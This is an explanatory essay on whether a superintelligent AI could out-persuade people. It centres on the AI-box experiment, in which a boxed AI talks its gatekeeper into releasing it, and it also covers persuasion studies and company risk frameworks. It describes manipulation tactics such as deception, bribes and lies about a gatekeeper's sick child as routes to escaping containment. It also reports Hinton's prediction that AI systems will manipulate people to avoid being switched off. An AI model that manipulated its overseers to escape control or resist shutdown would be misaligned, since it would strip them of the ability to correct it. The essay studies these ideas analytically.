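# Could a far more intelligent system out-argue ordinary people, and why do many say it could not?

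## The dispute and what "outwitting someone in argument" can mean

Superhuman persuasion is the ability to change what people believe or do more effectively than the best human persuaders. People have argued since at least 2002 about whether an artificial intelligence could have this ability, and how far it could go. That year, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, wrote on a web page that "a transhuman can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". He contrasted this with the view of people who doubted that an AI could persuade them to let it out of confinement once they had made up their minds: "I can't imagine how even a real transhuman AI could persuade me".

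"Letting it out" refers to a proposal for keeping a dangerous AI safe. Programmers would build it inside sealed hardware, communicate with it through a single channel, and open the box only when they were convinced it was harmless. Yudkowsky thought the programmers were the weak point. In the dialogue he wrote to go with the two sentences, one character says, "Humans are not secure". The other at first doesn't see how mere talk could make him open the box, then declares that there is no chance of it because he can always just say no. His second claim goes further, from what he can imagine to what can happen. The two original sentences don't contradict each other, since people often experience things they could not have imagined. Yudkowsky offered to settle the matter with a role-played game in which he played the AI and the doubter played the gatekeeper, the person who has resolved to refuse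 one request.

The economist Bryan Caplan put the doubters' case in a 2023 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The host, Rob Wiblin, had just granted that even a superintelligent machine could manipulate people only so far, though nobody knows where the limits lie. Caplan went further, saying he had "great confidence" that not even the most incredible intelligence in the universe could construct "10 words that will make me kill myself". "Words don't work that way," he added. Wiblin agreed, and the two moved on to whether machines might prevail by sheer numbers, without discussing whether a thousand words, or a year of conversation, could succeed where ten words would fail.

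Two men who run AI companies take the other side. They see the technology up close, but they also have an interest in its looking powerful. Sam Altman of OpenAI forecast in an October 2023 post that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" well before it overtook people in general intelligence. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, posted on 19 October 2026 that many people, possibly including himself, will "get one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences" ("one-shotted" is gamers' slang for defeated by a single hit). *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reproduces both posts to show that the worry extends to the top of the industry. Musk gave no evidence that such a system exists, as the headline of IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026) points out.

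Altman's worry has changed since 2023. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an October 2025 interview, he described persuasion that nobody intends, in which the whole world talks to one model, the model keeps learning from those conversations, and along the way it "subtly convinces you of something". The interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he finds people "pretty hard to persuade", and Altman hoped Cowen was right.

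Caplan, Altman and Musk are mostly addressing different questions, and all three could be right. Caplan denied that ten words could make one man take his own life. Altman predicted a persuader better than the best humans, but even the best humans often fail. A very good doorstep fundraiser, for example, is still turned down all day. Musk predicted that many people will succumb, possibly including himself.

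### What counts as persuading

A transhuman intelligence, or superintelligence, is a mind well beyond the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. The persuader is the one trying to change the listener's mind. Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, fairly or not. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses the listener's judgement, for instance by deceiving them.

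Some writers define persuasion differently. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, limits "persuasion" to giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and excludes manipulation. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, counts nearly any directed social influence, whether on beliefs, emotions, attention or identity, and explicitly includes deception.

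The distinction matters because people may answer differently depending on what they take "persuasion" to mean. Someone who takes it to mean fair argument will find irresistible persuasion close to absurd, since there seems no reason why every conclusion, including the false ones, should have a good argument for it. The same person may change their answer on learning that lies, flattery, blackmail and bribes are all allowed. Some of the confidence behind the "no" therefore probably comes from how people understand the word. Persuasion in the wide sense can also be benign. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind, whose remarks appear in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, says that manipulation can do good, for example when it gets people to eat better.

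"Outwitting someone in argument" is even vaguer, because it can mean winning the debate, changing the person's beliefs or changing what they do. If the gatekeeper admits he has run out of replies but keeps the box shut, the AI has won the debate but is still confined. He might also come to believe that the AI is harmless and still follow his instructions. It is just as common for people to sign, donate or give way to end a conversation without changing their beliefs.

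Researchers therefore have reason to measure beliefs and actions separately. A common measure for beliefs is the attitude shift, which is the change in a listener's agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, in percentage points, compared with a control group. Google DeepMind (2026) described a study design that measures both beliefs and actions. The researchers record each participant's attitude, assign the participant at random to one of three groups (explicit steering by an AI, non-explicit steering by an AI, or a comparison group without AI), and then measure the attitude again and test what the participant does. They also distinguish efficacy (whether the manipulation works) from propensity (how readily the model tries it), because a system could be good at manipulation but rarely attempt it, or the reverse.

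Suppose the gatekeeper opens the box because the AI has told him, falsely, that his daughter is ill and that only it can cure her. The AI has manipulated him, though his reasoning from the lie onwards may be faultless. If his daughter really is ill and the AI really can cure her, the same words are a bargain. He may think the AI is as dangerous as before but want the cure more than he wants to avoid the danger. A persuader with nothing to give is badly placed to bargain. A transhuman intelligence behind a text terminal couldn't offer a test drive, as a car dealer can, but it would have answers to give, and some answers (a cure, a design, a way to beat a competitor) are worth more than anything a car dealer sells.

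Yudkowsky had to decide which of these would count in his game. Under his rules, the person playing the AI may lie freely and may promise the gatekeeper "the moon and the stars on a diamond chain", as long as the promise stays inside the story. The player may not use real money or real thugs. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the release phrase in answer to some other question doesn't count either, because the gatekeeper has to let the AI out voluntarily.

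That last rule doesn't fit well with the claim it was supposed to test. To "take over a human mind" sounds like outright control, in which the text would make the gatekeeper open the door whatever he thought about it. Persuading someone to open a door for bad reasons is a milder and much more familiar kind of influence.

Caplan's example shows how different deception is from control. He is very probably right that no ten words would make him choose to die. But a ten-word lie such as "The bridge is safe and your children are already across" could kill a man who believed it, because it would give him good reason to walk onto a broken bridge. "Getting someone to act against their interests" can therefore mean persuading them to do something they know will harm them, which would be a remarkable feat, or hiding the harm from them, which swindlers do every day.

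### How one claim becomes many

The claim that "it could talk people into things" leaves open which people, which things, through what channel, how fast, and with how much at risk. Whether the claim is true depends on each of these details.

The safety of a box depends on how many people a persuader can try and how many it must convince, as well as on its skill. Claims about outwitting "someone", "most people" and "anyone" are therefore different, though they are easy to confuse. If any one gatekeeper can open the box, a persuader who can try many of them needs only one to give way. With a hundred gatekeepers who each have an independent 1% chance of giving way, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If five gatekeepers must all agree, and a persuader has an even, independent chance with each, its chance of getting out is 0.5^5, or about 3%. The second persuader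 is fifty times as likely to win any single conversation but far less likely to escape. Independence is a generous assumption in both cases, because colleagues warn each other and an argument that works on one may work on the next.

What the persuader wants the listener to accept matters as much. A persuader needs no charm to convince someone of a truth that comes with a proof, and a mind that knows far more than anyone else will have more surprising truths to offer. Few sceptics would deny that a transhuman intelligence could convince people of such truths. It is harder to convince people of a falsehood, at least when they can check it, and harder still to persuade them to do something they know to be ruinous.

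The people in the dispute also imagine very different amounts of conversation. Caplan allowed his persuader ten words, which take a few seconds to read. Yudkowsky's players had at least two hours of typing, perhaps a few thousand words. Altman's accidental persuader talks to most of humanity for years. A persuader's throughput is how much text it can produce in a given time, and a machine's is far higher than any human's, whatever the quality of the text.

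That text can persuade only people who read it. Simon thinks being persuasive is easier than getting people's attention, and Tadepalli similarly says that AIs can out-debate people but cannot make them listen. Under Yudkowsky's rules, the AI player doesn't have to win the gatekeeper's attention, because the gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up. That may be fair for someone whose job is to question the machine, but it provides little evidence about a stranger who deletes the message.

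The stakes also matter, because someone who would give away a pound after a pleasant chat would not give away a house. High stakes make people slower and more suspicious, though they also bring out fear and hope, which a manipulator can exploit. When Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the dangers in its safety framework, it described a capability that somebody could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in particular high-stakes contexts, over the course of a person's interactions with the model. This definition excludes isolated successes and trivial influence, but it doesn't specify how many people the model would have to sway.

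### A ladder of levels

People who argue about "superpersuasion", the informal name for persuasion beyond the human range, sometimes rank the possibilities from weakest to strongest, so that they argue about how strong it could be instead of whether it exists.

| Level | What the persuader can do |
|---|---|
| 1. Below human | Convince people of some things in favourable settings, but less well than a friend or a competent salesman |
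| 2. Ordinary human | Match a friend who badly wants something, or a good salesman |
| 3. Charismatic leader | Match the most persuasive people in history, who have given followers entirely new aims in life |
| 4. Beyond any human | Do what level 3 does to vast numbers of people at once, with a separate approach to each; or bring one person to acts wholly out of character, by means that nobody watching could explain |
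| 5. Arbitrary control | Make anyone do anything that their body is able to do |

Level 4 contains two abilities, one wide and one deep. The wide one is easier to believe in because it requires only that a level 3 persuader exist, that someone run many copies of it, and that tailoring the message to each person adds something, though this last condition is not obvious. The deep one requires that the human mind can be influenced in ways we don't yet know about, and that words can do it.

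Four tasks illustrate how much power each level gives a persuader. The easiest is convincing somebody that 2 + 2 = 4. A persuader at level 1 can do this because the listener already believes it and can check it on their fingers, so success isn't evidence of power over anyone.

Selling a car belongs to level 2, and dealers do it every day, but mostly to people who already wanted a car. Selling one to a contented cyclist without a licence is a different task, and even an excellent car salesman may be bad at it. Success with willing listeners is therefore weak evidence of an ability to persuade unwilling ones. The same problem applies to hypnosis, which is usually thought to work only on willing and suggestible people, and to be unable to make them hurt anyone.

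Level 3 is getting a person to give their life to a cause. This happens, so it is possible. But the leaders who managed it won over only some people, in some places, often with years of effort and the help of crowds, comrades and posters. Much of their influence came from the situation. Rasputin, for example, influenced the last Tsar's family largely because they believed he could heal their sick son, while others at court, who had no such need of him, hated him. A persuader confined to a text window would lack the crowds and posters, but it could be a patient, well-informed companion at any hour, which no leader of a mass movement has been to each follower.

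The last example, killing a relative, depends on how the blanks are filled in. Some people do kill at another person's urging, so human persuaders can manage "someone, after long preparation". A persuader could also deceive a nurse about what is in a syringe, without changing what the nurse values. But no known persuader has come close to getting an ordinary person who loves their grandmother to kill her, fully aware of what they are doing, after five minutes of text. That would take at least the deep half of level 4, and level 5 if it worked on everybody.

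Others have divided the levels of persuasive ability differently. Linch uses four tiers: the median human, the median professional at their own trade, the peak human (such as Bill Clinton in a room full of voters), and anything meaningfully better than that in several important ways. Two of the tiers below the top are useful for judging today's systems, but the top tier covers everything from "somewhat better than Clinton" to mind control, and the dispute is about that range.

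OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a company policy for tracking catastrophic risks, included a scale of this kind for persuasion, one of the four risks it tracked. At "low", a model's output is about as persuasive as a low-quality article. "Medium" matches typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece, or a one-to-one conversation with an ordinary person. "High" matches a "country-wide change agent". At "critical", the model can get "almost anyone" to act on a belief that goes against their own natural interest. The scale leaves out cost, but OpenAI noted separately that strong persuasion is rare because it takes people a lot of work, whereas a model could produce anything up to its own level for almost nothing. Even a "medium" model would therefore be something new, because its supply of persuasion would be unlimited.

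OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list in the next version, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the change. Persuasion still has a minor role in the framework, as the "social engineering" that a model acting on its own over a long period might need to cause some other harm.

### Three versions of the claim

Most of what people say about a persuasive superintelligence comes down to one of three claims.

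1. *The weak version.* An AI system can persuade better than the best human persuaders at particular tasks in particular settings.
2. *The middle version.* A transhuman intelligence that had time and the listener's attention could bring most people to hold serious false beliefs, or take serious actions, that they would have refused at the outset and that go against their interests. It would succeed with many people who were on their guard.
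3. *The strong version.* A transhuman intelligence could get practically anyone to do practically anything, quickly and through text alone, whatever they had resolved beforehand.

Altman's 2023 forecast is the weak version plus a prediction about timing, and for some tasks it has already come true. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, called "definitive" a set of experiments in which AI systems beat expert humans at shifting people's views on policy and at raising money for charity. Linch looked at the same experiments a few months later and still placed current AI below the median professional at persuasion broadly construed. They can both accept every result, because Clark was describing the tasks in the experiments, while Linch was describing all the kinds of persuasion that salesmen, diplomats and comedians do. "Superhuman persuasion" is therefore close to meaningless without a named task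 and setting. A persuader can also beat every human rival while barely changing the views of nearly all its listeners.

Informed people disagree mainly about the middle version. Musk's post belongs here on a natural reading, and so does OpenAI's "critical" step, though "almost anyone" puts it near the upper edge. The gatekeeper who opens the box also belongs here, if most gatekeepers would open it. Yudkowsky's practical argument against boxes requires less, because one persuadable person with the key is enough to defeat a box. Someone can therefore think that sealed hardware is a poor safeguard and that the middle version is false.

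Read literally, Yudkowsky's talk of taking over a mind amounts to the strong version, which Caplan rejected. Caplan's ten-word example is a good counterexample to that version, since "practically anything" includes suicide and "quickly" includes ten words. It doesn't refute the middle version, because someone who could resist every ten-word sentence could still sign whatever a source put in front of him after a year of excellent advice from it.

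## "I cannot imagine what it could say"

The doubter in Yudkowsky's dialogue couldn't imagine anything the AI could say that would make him open the box. This is probably the commonest reason for the confident "no". Written out as an argument, it goes like this:

1. I can think of no words that would move me.
2. If there were any such words, I could think of them.
3. So there are none.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise is usually an honest report, but the second is doubtful. Finding something is often much harder than responding to it. People laugh at jokes they could never have made up, and someone who has been stuck on a crossword clue all morning can see at once that the printed answer is right.

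When people think of a fair argument good enough to change their minds, they change them. So at any given moment they know of no sufficient argument against the views they hold, including the views they will drop by next year. They can still imagine evidence they don't have. A juror who is sure the accused is guilty may know that film of him in another city that night would change her mind. People can also imagine a bribe or a threat. Searching one's own imagination is therefore of some use, but it is a poor way to find a new argument.

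A more careful doubter would replace "I could think of them" with "I would probably have thought of them". That turns the argument into one about probability, so we can work out how strong it is.

### What a failed search is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. Let W be the hypothesis that there are words that would get a particular person to do a particular thing. Let F be the fact that this person has tried to think of such words and failed. Then:

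P(W | F) = P(F | W) × P(W) / [P(F | W) × P(W) + P(F | not W) × P(not W)]

If no such words exist, the person is bound to fail, so P(F | not W) is 1. The two remaining numbers are P(W), the probability the person gave to W before searching, and P(F | W), the chance of failing to think of the words even though they exist, which we can call the miss rate.

Suppose the person starts with even odds. With a miss rate of 95%, the probability after failing is 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.5), or about 49%, so the search has changed almost nothing. With a miss rate of 20% it is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%, and the failure is a real reason for doubt. Other starting points give these results:

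| Probability before the search | After failing, miss rate 95% | After failing, miss rate 20% | After failing, miss rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.5% | 64.3% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 48.7% | 16.7% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 2.2% | 0.1% |

Someone who starts at even odds that persuasive words exist, and then fails to think of any, should drop to 1% only if they would miss such words about once in a hundred searches when they do exist. Hardly anyone is that good at finding them, so people who are nearly certain after a few minutes' thought that no such words exist were probably nearly certain before they started.

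It is reasonable to start out confident if you have a general reason. We know that no even number above two is prime, though nobody has checked them all. Caplan's confidence that no ten words could make him kill himself must also rest on a general reason. He can't have checked every combination, since a vocabulary of only a thousand words yields 10^30 strings of ten. He does give a general reason, that words don't work that way, but it needs its own defence. His failure to imagine a counterexample adds very little support.

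How often a person misses a possibility depends on what they are searching. In noughts and crosses, each of the nine squares is empty or holds a nought or a cross, so the board can look at most 3^9, or 19,683, ways. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that anyone who learns the basic strategy can draw against a perfect opponent. If such a player sees no way for the opponent to win, there isn't one, however clever the opponent. In chess, by contrast, each side has 20 possible first moves, which makes 400 positions after one move each, and the number soon exceeds what a person could list. A beginner who sees no way for a grandmaster to hurt him has learned hardly anything about whether there is one.

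Conversation is much more like chess than noughts and crosses. The words can be about anything the listener cares about, though a text window may look limited because only words can pass through it. Two of the role-played games described below ran to about 13,000 and 17,000 words.

It also matters who is searching for a persuasive argument, and how hard. Someone who thinks for a few minutes and would rather not find one hasn't searched well. If a company hired fifty skilled negotiators, offered them a prize and let them work on one volunteer for a year, their failure would be fairly good evidence that human persuaders couldn't convince that volunteer. It would be weaker evidence about a transhuman intelligence, which might find words that all fifty negotiators missed.

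### Expecting a result without foreseeing the steps

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he submitted a story about a mind greater than a human one. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains ideas about advanced AI, quotes the anecdote and concludes that an author can tell readers a character is a genius but has to supply the character's words, which can't be much cleverer than the author.

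We can still know some things about such a mind. Deep Blue was the IBM program that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of its moves could have played as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win and had good reason to think it would succeed. As a chess program gets stronger, people become less sure of its next move but more sure that it will win.

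Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is, and RandomBlue then picks a move at random with those probabilities. You have the same expectations about the next move for both programs, but you expect very different results. If RandomBlue plays a move you thought unlikely, it has probably blundered, but if Deep Blue does, you have probably overlooked something and should think your position is worse than you did before. A gatekeeper who hears a transhuman persuader say something apparently pointless should perhaps react as you should to Deep Blue's unlikely move.

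Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) shows what such predictions depend on with the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict a single turn, but you know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city. You can therefore predict that you will arrive, as long as there is a road to the airport. A reader of the essay remarked that in Kasparov's case, our knowledge comes from his record. He has beaten ordinary chess masters, so we expect him to beat the next one.

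We can assume a persuasive superintelligence's goal, but the two sides disagree about its ability to persuade, and it has no track record. The existing evidence comes from less capable systems with milder aims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), for example, found that AI persuaders outperformed human experts in typed conversation. Some positions are also unwinnable, and even Kasparov loses if he gives away enough pieces at the start. The chess example therefore shows that "it can't" doesn't follow from "I can't see how", but it doesn't establish that a superintelligence would win.

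Doubters often ask for an example of what a far more intelligent system could say. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 book on the ethics of AI, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explains that nobody can meet a demand of this kind, because a human can't give an example of an option that no human could have dreamed of. He instead imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them. In one of his stories, the humans get great satisfaction from spearing anteaters that threaten a colony, and they end up farming anteaters across much of the land so that they can release them beside the ants and kill them. The ants couldn't have foreseen this, and no one could explain it to them afterwards, because they can't grasp what an anteater farm is.

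Conitzer is writing about how hard it would be to instruct a superintelligence, and the comparison fits persuasion less well. An anteater farm works whether or not the ants understand it, but persuasive words must normally make sense to the listener. Yudkowsky's example of the air conditioner is closer. People in the eleventh century knew that cold river water could cool a house, but they wouldn't have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they lacked the physics. Most persuasive text would probably be even less alien. Listeners would understand every sentence of it but could not have written it, much as students can follow a proof they would never have found.

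### Why the unimaginable proves nothing by itself

The reply "you can't imagine it because it is cleverer than you" is weak because it could be used to defend a claim about any power. Nobody can imagine how a superintelligence would read minds through a wall, or build a machine that runs forever without fuel. If our failure to imagine a method were a reason to believe that one exists, we would have to believe in these powers too.

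Some things are beyond any intelligence. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, gives an example. When a pinball bounces between round disks, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold at each bounce. AI Impacts calculates that after twelve bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown to the size of the disks. (Five to the twelfth power is about 244 million, and that many atoms in a row stretch a couple of centimetres.) Nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than the width of an atom, so no mind can predict where the ball will be after the twelfth bounce.

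The objection is correct, and it limits what either side can conclude from the Bayes calculation. A failed search with a high miss rate leaves the probability roughly where it was. If it was low for good reasons, it should stay low. Raising it requires a different kind of evidence.

There is some evidence that a far more intelligent system could out-argue people. People do get talked into things they had firmly resolved against, so persuading them, unlike building a machine that runs without fuel, breaks no law of nature. Some persuaders are also reliably better than others, which suggests that skill makes a difference. But these facts don't establish the middle version of the claim, which is about most people and serious matters. Success might keep rising with intelligence until it reached that level, or it might level off long before.

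The pinball case can also mislead. A good player can't predict the ball any better than AI Impacts can, but keeps it in play by watching it and hitting it back with the flippers. Similarly, a persuader doesn't need to foresee the whole conversation if it can read each reply and adjust. It would have plenty of chances to do that in two hours of typing, but none in Caplan's ten words.

### The role-played games

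Yudkowsky devised his game to test doubters' claim that they cannot imagine what the system could say. When a member of a mailing list called the idea ridiculous, Yudkowsky (2002) replied that the game's point was to show people who talk this way "that they are wrong".

The rules give each side large advantages. The gatekeeper can resist by using logic or bad logic, flatly refusing, or dropping out of character, and decides any dispute about the rules. The AI player controls the facts of the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can type that it has supplied one, and within the game the cure is real. The gatekeeper can't consult friends or hand the decision to a committee. If the box stays shut, the AI player pays the gatekeeper a small sum agreed in advance.

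Yudkowsky won the first two games, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and against David McFadzean that July for $20. McFadzean knew that Russell had lost but didn't believe the same could happen to him. The players had agreed only on secrecy and a minimum of two hours. Yudkowsky wrote the other rules afterwards and said he had followed the ones for the AI player in both games. People then began to offer him thousands of dollars to play. By his own account, he played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two, which brought his record to three wins in five. He said he stopped partly because he disliked the person he became when he was losing.

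A single win is enough to refute some sweeping claims, provided the gatekeeper really meant to refuse and both players kept to the rules. These claims include "nobody who has resolved to refuse can be talked round by text in a few hours", "anyone who can't imagine being persuaded is safe", and "it would take more than a human to do it". One win doesn't refute "most people would refuse" or "I would refuse". There is also little support for the claim that practically anyone can be persuaded, since the player lost two games out of five.

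In principle, the games could also give a direct estimate of P(W | F), which was only a guess in the Bayes calculation. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who wanted to use a box to contain a transhuman AI and who said they couldn't imagine how it would persuade them, so their search had already failed. If he had played a hundred such people, chosen at random, and published every result, the share who gave way would have been the estimate. It would have been a low one, since a better persuader might have found words that he missed. Nobody has run anything like that, and Yudkowsky called his results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

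The best-documented later games are those of a pseudonymous player called Tuxedage, who lost a first attempt in January 2013 and won later that year. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013), Tuxedage writes that the losing gatekeeper, SoundLogic, couldn't imagine what class of arguments might work and agreed to play out of curiosity. (In the second win, Tuxedage played the gatekeeper.) Another forum member read the log and confirmed that the players had kept to the rules, which Tuxedage had tightened so that gatekeepers had to read and answer the AI's messages and couldn't browse the web while they waited. When someone later asked whether the decision still seemed right, SoundLogic said no, "after a fair bit of thought". The change of mind had worn off, but a gatekeeper who is persuaded only briefly can still let the AI out.

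Tuxedage then lost two games, and *AI Box Experiment Update #3* (2013) gives both players' forecasts from before each one. A gatekeeper named Alexei, who had written that it was "not that hard to say no", gave Tuxedage a 2% chance of winning, while Tuxedage estimated 90%. The other gatekeeper, who stayed anonymous, put it at less than 1%, while Tuxedage estimated 85%. The gatekeepers' forecasts were better, but both gatekeepers thought afterwards that they had been badly overconfident. Alexei said he nearly gave way several times, and concluded that failing to think of a persuasive argument is "a terrible method of estimating how likely I am to be persuaded".

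Once Alexei had money on the game, he spent a week and a half thinking about it and realised that in some circumstances he might have to open the box, for instance if, in the story, extraordinarily careful designers had built the AI. He asked to change the rules so that he, not Tuxedage, would decide the facts of the story. He had found no reason to open the box when he first looked but found some after thinking for longer, so his first search must have missed a substantial share of the possible reasons.

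The two lost games also tested a different claim from Yudkowsky's. Alexei already thought it 99% likely that a real superhuman AI would beat him, and the anonymous player put it at 50%, but neither could imagine losing to a human. The same is true of Datawitch (2024), in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. Datawitch told a housemate called Ra that losing was impossible, spent the day before the game wondering what Ra would try, and gave in after about four hours. These games show how badly people can misjudge other people, but they don't show a sceptic about superintelligence changing his mind, as Tuxedage admitted about the two lost games.

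### How far to trust the results

Yudkowsky forbade both players to reveal anything but the outcome because he didn't want onlookers to read a log and decide that those words would never have worked on them. That worry is reasonable, since different words might have worked on a different gatekeeper. Privacy also lets players speak freely, and Datawitch said things to Ra that they would not have wanted on a public forum. But secrecy leaves outsiders still unable to imagine what could persuade a gatekeeper, which is the problem the game was meant to fix. One reader of Tuxedage's reports found the players' emotional reactions so hard to picture that he was inclined to think the whole thing was made up. Someone else pointed out that people too proud to admit an argument would work on them can often see that it would work on somebody else, so a published log might persuade them after all.

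Outsiders also cannot rule out that a gatekeeper took a bribe, or gave in so that people would take the dangers of AI more seriously. A reader of Datawitch's account suggested letting a trusted third party read the log and report only whether each of these had happened. The cryptographer Hal Finney had earlier proposed letting the public question the gatekeeper beforehand to see how firm their resolve was, and Yudkowsky printed this proposal beneath his rules.

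The number of wins is hard to interpret because nobody knows the number of games, and people who let the AI out are more likely to write about it than people who simply refuse for two hours. One gatekeeper who had won easily and never written it up made this point in a comment under Datawitch's account. Before the two losses, Tuxedage called wins for the AI player "the exception rather than the norm" and knew of hardly any apart from Yudkowsky's and their own. In later comments, Tuxedage reported one more win, which made two in five as the AI player, but also said that luck plays a large part and that the four or five public logs they had seen all ended with the AI still in the box. Five wins in ten is therefore the combined record of two unusually determined players, and is weak evidence of how an ordinary persuader would do.

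The gatekeepers are not typical either. Tuxedage counted about twenty would-be gatekeepers for every person willing to play the AI, so the AI player can choose among them. *AI in a box* (2011), a forum discussion, raised the suspicion that Yudkowsky, who has many admirers, was in effect selecting people who already had some sympathy with his ideas. Members of his circle also pride themselves on following an argument wherever it leads, which may be a weakness in a gatekeeper. A prison guard with no interest in philosophy might be much harder to persuade. But people who volunteer to prove that nobody can persuade them have a strong motive to hold out.

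Gatekeepers may also not treat the game as real. *about the ai box experiment* argues that a win shows only that Yudkowsky can persuade someone to post a message saying that they let him out. Posting a message endangers nobody, and a gatekeeper might do it out of generosity, boredom or admiration for a good performance. The person who lost Yudkowsky's third game later said that they had meant to be indifferent to the stakes, and doubted that he could beat anyone with a real motive to win. The few known results fit that suspicion. Russell and McFadzean gave in with $10 and $20 at stake, Tuxedage earned $20 from SoundLogic's game plus another $40 for winning, and Datawitch had no money on the game. Alexei, who held out, was paying $300 to play and would have paid $750 if he had let the AI out. But his game also had the altered rules, so the money may not have made the difference. A reader commenting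 on Datawitch's account offered to be the gatekeeper at odds of ten to one, staking at least $10,000 against $1,000, and predicted that no one would accept. At those odds, the AI player would need a better than one in eleven chance of winning to expect a profit.

Raising the stakes also makes the game less realistic in one way. Even if the AI player convinces a gatekeeper that opening the box is right within the story, a gatekeeper with $10,000 at stake still has an excellent reason, unrelated to the AI, to keep it shut. A real gatekeeper who became convinced that the AI was safe and could cure his daughter would have no such reason. He would also have far more to fear from a mistake than any player has had, and far more to hope for if the AI was telling the truth.

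## Pride, and the experience of being the cleverest species

Those who think a superintelligence could persuade most people usually explain the doubters' certainty in one of two ways. One is that humans have never had to deal with a mind much cleverer than their own, and have come to take that for a law of nature. The other is pride, since admitting that someone could persuade you feels like admitting a weakness. Either explanation could be true and the doubters could still be right about what a superintelligence could do.

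### Never having met anything cleverer

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, makes the point about inexperience by asking for examples. HotHardware's *Godfather Of AI Says Artificial Intelligence Could Destroy Humanity In 30 Years* reports that on BBC Radio 4 in December 2024 he asked how many examples anyone knows of "a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent thing". He thought there were very few. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), which the Nobel organisation recorded the same month, he could name only one good example, a baby controlling its mother. He added that the two don't differ much in intelligence and that it took a lot of evolution to produce the arrangement. When he later put the question to the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz, Kantrowitz answered "Zero", according to *Geoffrey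 Hinton's Warning*.

Hinton thinks people are not used to the idea of something more intelligent than they are. He told another podcast that anyone who wants to know what life is like when you're not the "apex intelligence" should "ask a chicken" (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025).

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares humans facing a more intelligent system to gorillas facing humans, which he calls the "gorilla problem" (summarised in TeamDay's *Stuart Russell*). According to Project Syndicate's *Which AI Risks Matter?*, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the human line around ten million years ago. The two species still share almost 98% of their genes, but humans grew much bigger brains and took over the world, and what happens to gorillas now depends largely on what humans decide. In Handelsblatt's interview with Russell, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO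 loszuwerden* (2026), the comparison is with chimpanzees facing humans.

Experience with human persuaders could make someone too confident. A woman might have turned down a thousand sales pitches in a row. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for someone who starts with no knowledge of the odds, puts the chance that the next pitch will work at (0 + 1) / (1000 + 2), or about one in a thousand. But this estimate applies only if the next pitch comes from the same sort of source as the others, which all came from human beings. She has faced no superintelligences, and with no trials the formula gives (0 + 1) / (0 + 2), or one half, which reflects only her lack of evidence. Her experience is a good guide to salesmen, but she would be wrong to treat it as a guide to minds in general.

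The point about inexperience weakens one argument for the confident "no". It gives much less support to the opposite conclusion, because Hinton's question and Russell's gorillas are about control, not persuasion. Humans gained control over gorillas with axes, guns and farms, and couldn't have persuaded them of anything because the two species have no language in common. The gorillas' fate is a reason to worry about sharing a planet with something cleverer, but it is very little evidence about who would win an argument.

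Hinton does connect the two. Fortune (2023) reports that he expects AI systems to avoid being switched off because "they will be able to manipulate people", thanks to what they will have learnt. That is a separate prediction and needs its own evidence.

Hinton's list of examples may also be too short. In two letters to the Guardian, published as *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot*, Withers and Burt (2025) replied that people do not control everything around them, and pointed to slavery and political oppression. Slaveholders controlled many people who were cleverer than they were. The journalist Ian Leslie complains in his newsletter, The Ruffian, that people in AI use the word "intelligence" loosely and that Hinton relies on it heavily. Hinton could fairly answer that humans are all close together in intelligence and that his question is about large gaps. But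 the only large gaps anyone has observed are between humans and animals, and conversation plays no part in those cases.

Hinton's example of the mother and baby shows more than he draws from it. He explained on the podcast that the baby is in control because the mother can't bear the sound of it crying. Her brain responds strongly to the crying, so it works even though she is far cleverer than the baby and knows exactly what is going on. This means one creature can influence another without winning an argument, and understanding how the influence works doesn't necessarily stop it. We can't tell from the example whether adults have other responses that strong, which text could trigger and a persuader could find without millions of years of evolution to help.

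Although humans as a species have never met anything cleverer, individuals often deal with people who are cleverer than they are. Everyone starts life as a child among adults, and most people will at some point consult a lawyer or a doctor who can out-think them on the matter at hand. They often do what the doctor tells them. But plenty of brilliant people can't persuade their own teenagers to tidy a bedroom. Ordinary life therefore offers some evidence about being the less clever party, but that evidence is mixed and covers only the human range of intelligence.

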